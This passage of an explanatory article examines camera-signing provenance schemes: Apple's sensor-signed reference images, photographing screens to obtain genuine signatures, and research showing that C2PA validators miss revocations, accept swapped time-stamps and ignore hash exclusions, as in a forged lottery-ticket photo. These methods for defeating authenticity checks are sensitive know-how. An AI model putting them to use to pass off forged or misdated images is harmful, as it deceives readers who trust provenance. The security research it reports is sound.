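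If the photographer wants a viewable reference image, the phone uploads the negative to Private Cloud Compute, a system of servers that Apple designed so that even Apple cannot see the data they process. The servers check the sensor's signature, convert the raw data into a picture, and have Apple's signing service sign it. Apple says outside experts can examine the software to verify that it does not alter the negative.

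This design addresses all three routes. The sensor signs only what it has just captured, so nobody can insert a stored file as Horshack did. An attacker who controls the phone's operating system should not be able to make the sensor sign other pixels. An edited copy may still mislead, but the reference image shows what the editor removed or added.

Reference images also do not reveal which phone took them, because they all carry Apple's signature. Apple can still revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor, a capability that Google's description of the Pixel 10 does not include.

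These are Apple's claims about its own design, published six days after it announced the phones. The mode works only with the main camera, and the photographer has to turn it on before taking the picture. It also concentrates trust in one company, which makes the phone, runs the servers and time-stamping, and decides what to revoke. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers questioned how far the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

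### Photographing a screen

The same developers noted that someone could aim the iPhone at a screen. If a sharp monitor shows an AI-generated picture of a flood, the sensor signs the image it captures, and the signature is accurate because a real iPhone did take that photograph at that time. Buchanan had predicted in August, before Apple published its design, that the company's control over both hardware and software might make attacks like this the easiest ones left.

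Apple has a second defense that might help. According to Sam Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, a private AI model scores whether the raw data have the physical characteristics expected of Apple's sensors. If a series of photos from one camera drifts too far from those characteristics, Apple can revoke everything from that sensor. Gregory works for the human-rights group WITNESS, and Apple briefed him before the launch. He notes that Apple's paper does not specify whether the model also checks for photographed screens, although specialist apps for capturing evidence have done so for some time.

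A model that checks for a genuine sensor may accept a photograph of a screen, because a genuine sensor took it. Some developers have suggested signing a depth measurement along with the picture, which could show that the camera was pointed at a flat monitor rather than a flooded street. This might catch careless attempts, though a distant scene can also register as flat on a short-range depth sensor. Any such test would also have to allow for honest photographs of screens, such as a reporter's picture of an airport departures board.

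## Do validators catch misused keys, false dates and altered files?

Once a forger has a genuine signature on a false picture, the validator is the reader's last protection. Golaszewski and colleagues found that validators can miss revoked certificates, wrong dates and changes made to a file after signing.

Eleven researchers, including Edward Zieglar of the US National Security Agency, examined version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, from May 2025, and a selection of validators. They revised their April 2026 study in June. A companion white paper extends the criticism to versions 2.3 and 2.4 and shows results from four validators: Verify, Adobe's Inspect, Verifieddit and ProofMode Verify.

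### Five security goals

Golaszewski and colleagues interpret C2PA as making only two security promises, that a validator will detect tampering with the manifest and that it will detect changes to the parts of the file the signature covers. They added three goals that they consider essential for any provenance system. The generator product and the validator should agree on the time-stamp. Two validators using the same version of the specification and the same trust lists should reach the same verdict. A validator should also detect a change to any part of the file, including metadata outside the manifest.

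The researchers built a formal model of the design to examine it separately from any product's bugs. Such a model defines the messages that the parties exchange and an attacker who can intercept or replace messages but cannot break the cryptography. Software then searches for every kind of outcome that the rules permit. In the notice for a February talk, Golaszewski and colleagues reported that the generator product and the validator reliably agree on the assertions but not on the time-stamp, so one claim can have competing time-stamps.

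The white paper concludes that C2PA meets none of the five goals, whereas the February notice stated that C2PA does make its assertions tamper-evident. The difference comes mostly from revocation. If a validator accepts a stolen key, the thief can write an entirely new manifest that passes a check for tampering. C2PA also never promised to meet the three added goals, although a reader who relies on a date or a location would probably expect it to.

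### A key misused from April 1

Suppose a photo agency's camera has a certificate valid from March 1 to May 31. On April 1, someone starts using the camera's key to sign fake pictures. The agency notices on April 20, and the certificate authority revokes the certificate, effective April 1.

A genuine photo with a time-stamp of March 15 should remain valid, because the agency still controlled the key that day. A forgery with a time-stamp of April 10 should fail. A photo without a time-stamp should also fail, whoever took it, because the validator can only use today's date. If the authority had set the revocation's effective date to April 20, the day the agency noticed, the April 10 forgery would pass.

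All this depends on news of the revocation reaching the validator. Under version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, a signer should request its certificate's status from the authority just before signing and attach the authority's signed response to the manifest. The validator then doesn't have to request the status itself, but this doesn't help against misuse that nobody has noticed yet. On April 10 the authority would still have reported the agency's certificate as good, and a validator may accept that attached response without checking again.

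The validator can instead query the authority online, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). C2PA made this query optional because it can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking. The concern is strongest for phones such as the Pixel 10, which uses a new certificate for every photo, so each query is about a single photo, perhaps one that a source has just leaked to a journalist.

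Golaszewski and colleagues argue that C2PA chose the wrong way to protect privacy. They want it to require revocation checks and to allow certificate revocation lists, in which an authority names all the certificates it has withdrawn. A validator downloads the whole list and looks up the certificate itself, so the authority doesn't learn which picture the reader is viewing. C2PA forbids signers to use these lists. It objects that a validator would have to download a complete list for each authority it encountered, which could be slow, and that a list could be too large to attach to a picture.

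The researchers have the better argument on privacy. The download problem also looks manageable while the official trust list has only a few dozen certificates, and a validator could fetch the revocation lists in advance. But single-use certificates could make some of these lists long if an authority had to withdraw every certificate issued to a compromised phone.

The forged Nikon picture from 2025 shows what can happen when checking is optional. Nikon had revoked the camera's certificate, yet Adobe's Inspect still reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, so Verifieddit may have reached the right result for another reason. Golaszewski and colleagues write that Inspect accepted the picture "over six months" after the revocation, but they date the revocation to November 2025 and the white paper to April 23, 2026, which would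 make the gap less than six months. Either gap was ample time for Inspect to detect the revocation.

### Moving the date

A time-stamp server certifies a hash of the camera's signature, so the camera has to sign first. Slightly simplified:

signature = Sign(camera's private key, claim)

time-stamp = Sign(server's private key, [ H(signature), time ])

The signature doesn't depend on the time-stamp, so anyone with the file can remove the time-stamp, request a new one for the same signature, and insert it without needing the camera's key. The camera's signature and the one on the new time-stamp will both pass. Golaszewski and colleagues did this to a picture, and Verify displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

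An honest server certifies the current time, so a replacement timestamp can only move the date later. Someone could make the agency's flood photo from March 15 look as if the camera had signed it in May, after a second flood. C2PA's rules require the validator to reject the manifest if the new date falls outside the certificate's validity period, so the latest possible date for this photo is May 31.

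A later date can also discredit a genuine photo. If someone gave the March 15 photo a new time-stamp on April 10, it would appear to come from the period when the forger was using the key, and a validator that checked revocation properly would reject it.

C2PA adds the time-stamp after signing so that it covers the finished signature, including the certificate, and proves that the signature existed by a certain time. Since version 2.2, a camera may also include its own clock's reading in the signed data, where nobody can change it unnoticed. But validators don't have to check that reading, and those that do test only whether it falls within the certificate's validity period and is no later than the time-stamp, so they still accept a time-stamp that somebody has moved to a later date. A validator that displayed both dates would at least let readers notice a gap of several weeks.

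Golaszewski and colleagues propose placing time-stamped evidence in a signed assertion, so that an attacker could not replace it without breaking the camera's signature. Apple's sensor-signing mode does something similar when it includes a time-stamp from before the shot. The server's certificate is another weak point, because C2PA does not require validators to check whether an authority has revoked it.

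### Pictures that expire

Certificates expire partly to limit how long a stolen key remains useful, and a signed picture can remain valid after its certificate expires only if it has a time-stamp. C2PA nonetheless writes that a camera's manifest "would remain valid indefinitely". It encourages time-stamps but doesn't require them, because many cameras work offline.

Both Verify and Inspect rejected the image from Arizona's secretary of state that had validated a year earlier. Golaszewski and colleagues do not say whether it had a time-stamp, so the cause might have been a missing time-stamp or a change in the validators' trust lists. They compare how briefly the image validated with US rules that require officials to keep election records for 22 months and lenders to keep certain records for 25 months. Those rules do not require signatures to keep validating, but an archive that relied on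 the signature to show that nobody had altered a record would have lost that evidence before the retention period ended.

Version 2.2 introduced a partial remedy. According to C2PA, someone can add a time-stamp later in an update manifest, a new manifest that leaves the picture unchanged. An archive could do this for every signed file it receives, as long as the certificate has not yet expired.

Google's Pixel 10 can issue a time-stamp itself when it has no connection, which partly answers NIST's request for a way to date signatures offline. But the same phone then signs both the picture and the time. An attacker who could make the phone issue a false time could also date a picture too early, which they could not do by replacing an honest server's time-stamp. Buchanan wrote in October 2026 that he was "highly sceptical" of the feature but had not tested it.

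### Why a signature leaves gaps

Some file formats require the hash to skip other data besides the manifest. In a JPEG, the manifest comes before the image data, and the manifest's exact size isn't known until the camera has signed. The camera therefore reserves space with padding and excludes the padding from the hash too. In a PNG, Buchanan explains, each block ends with a checksum, a short number for catching accidental errors. The program has to correct the checksum of the manifest's block after inserting the signature, so the signature can't cover that checksum.

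Other gaps are deliberate. According to C2PA, version 2.2 of its specification began allowing the main hashing method to leave out whole sections of ordinary metadata. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such exclusions to privacy, because they let a photographer delete a location later without invalidating the signature. But the exclusions also let someone else change the location. The researchers altered the GPS location in a picture from a Pixel 10 Pro, and ProofMode Verify displayed the false location without detecting the change.

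Under C2PA's rules, a signer does not vouch for a location in ordinary metadata, even if the signature covers it, because the location is not one of the manifest's "created" assertions. The rule is consistent, but a reader who sees a map location beside a valid signature has no way of knowing that the signer does not vouch for it. Version 2.3 advises generator products to include ordinary metadata in the hash where possible and to copy supported details into a signed assertion.

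Golaszewski and colleagues suggest additional signatures so that a photographer could still delete a location but nobody could change it unnoticed. For example, one signature could cover the picture and another the location. C2PA's rules already let an editing program remove most kinds of assertion from an earlier manifest if it records the removal.

### Lottery numbers before the draw

Buchanan's picture from October 2026 appears to show a lottery ticket with the winning EuroMillions numbers for August 28. It has a valid signature, and a timestamp from an independent server dates it to several hours before the draw. Buchanan did photograph a ticket that day, but his manifest excluded the entire file from the hash, so the signature covered none of the picture and he could edit in the numbers after the draw. He wrote that none of the verification tools he could find reported anything unusual.

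The server accurately time-stamped the signature. Replacing a time-stamp can only make a picture look newer, but Buchanan made new content look old. He needed control over what the phone signed, which he had gained in his earlier work, so a stranger could not use the method to alter someone else's genuine photo. But an independent time-stamp offers less protection against a dishonest signer than readers might assume.

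Buchanan blamed the specification for permitting arbitrary exclusions, but the validators were probably also at fault. Version 2.3 requires a validator to reject a file if the exclusion range around the manifest contains anything other than the manifest and padding. In a JPEG such as Buchanan's, the validator must also compare the length of that range with that of the manifest's segments. On a plain reading, both rules should have caught a range that covered the whole picture.

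Those rules do not apply to a file's other exclusion ranges. For those, C2PA requires only an informational code, which is a note in the validator's results that does not make the file invalid and that an app need not show. Even a small range can be dangerous, because changing a few bytes in the wrong place can alter how a program displays the rest of the file. C2PA instructs generator products to make sure that changes to excluded data cannot affect how software interprets the file, but a malicious signer will ignore that instruction.

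Buchanan therefore recommends that C2PA list exactly which parts of each file format a signer may exclude and require validators to reject all other exclusions. For a PNG, the list might include the checksum of the manifest's block, which a validator can recalculate. Compiling these lists would take a lot of work, because C2PA supports many formats for images, video, audio, documents and fonts, and each would need its own analysis. Strict limits could also invalidate legitimate files that older products signed with wider exclusions. But they would take the choice of what to exclude away from signers, who can't be assumed to make it honestly.

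### When validators disagree

Files other than the Nikon picture also got conflicting results. Golaszewski and colleagues found that validators could disagree on whether the same image was valid, and even on whether AI had generated it. A reader who gets a warning from one site could try other sites until one shows no warning.

The researchers blame missing version numbers, permissive rules and a conformance program that does not inspect validators' code. C2PA only requires a validator to support one version of the specification. A validator may ignore features from versions it does not support and process the rest of the manifest. This keeps old software working with new files, but it also means that two validators can both follow the rules yet judge different parts of the same record.

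Validators can also differ because the specification's wording doesn't match its evident purpose. Taken literally, version 2.3's rule for online revocation checks accepts a time-stamped picture only if its date falls within the period that the authority's answer covers. If a validator checked the agency's March 15 photo in June, the answer would normally cover a period in June, so the validator would have to treat the certificate as revoked even if the authority reported it as good. C2PA is very unlikely to have intended this, and its rule for attached answers accepts earlier dates. But a validator built to follow the wording would give different results from one built to follow the purpose.

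### What newer versions changed

Golaszewski and colleagues report that version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, published around the start of 2026, adopted some of their suggestions. One of these appears to be that a generator product can now state which version of the specification it used. But the statement is optional, and C2PA describes it as purely informational, so validators may ignore it. A program that imports a signed picture can also record which trust list it used to check the earlier manifest, which would help someone investigate why two tools disagreed.

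When it announced version 2.3, C2PA (2026) promised "stronger security" through updated validation and tamper detection. But this version kept online revocation checks optional, kept the ban on revocation lists, and still placed the time-stamp outside the data that the camera signs. It also expanded the use of exclusion ranges in a second hashing method to make that method more flexible.

Google made changes too. The researchers had found that the first version of the Pixel 10's software followed the specification but left important metadata out of the signed claim. They say Google adopted some of their suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, although their example of an altered location also comes from that model.

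Version 2.4 followed in April 2026 and, according to Golaszewski and colleagues, addressed none of their concerns. C2PA does not appear to have replied publicly to the study or to Buchanan's lottery picture, so the reasons given in its specification are the closest available response. On October 2, Buchanan still cited version 2.4 as permitting exclusions, and Verify still accepted his picture.
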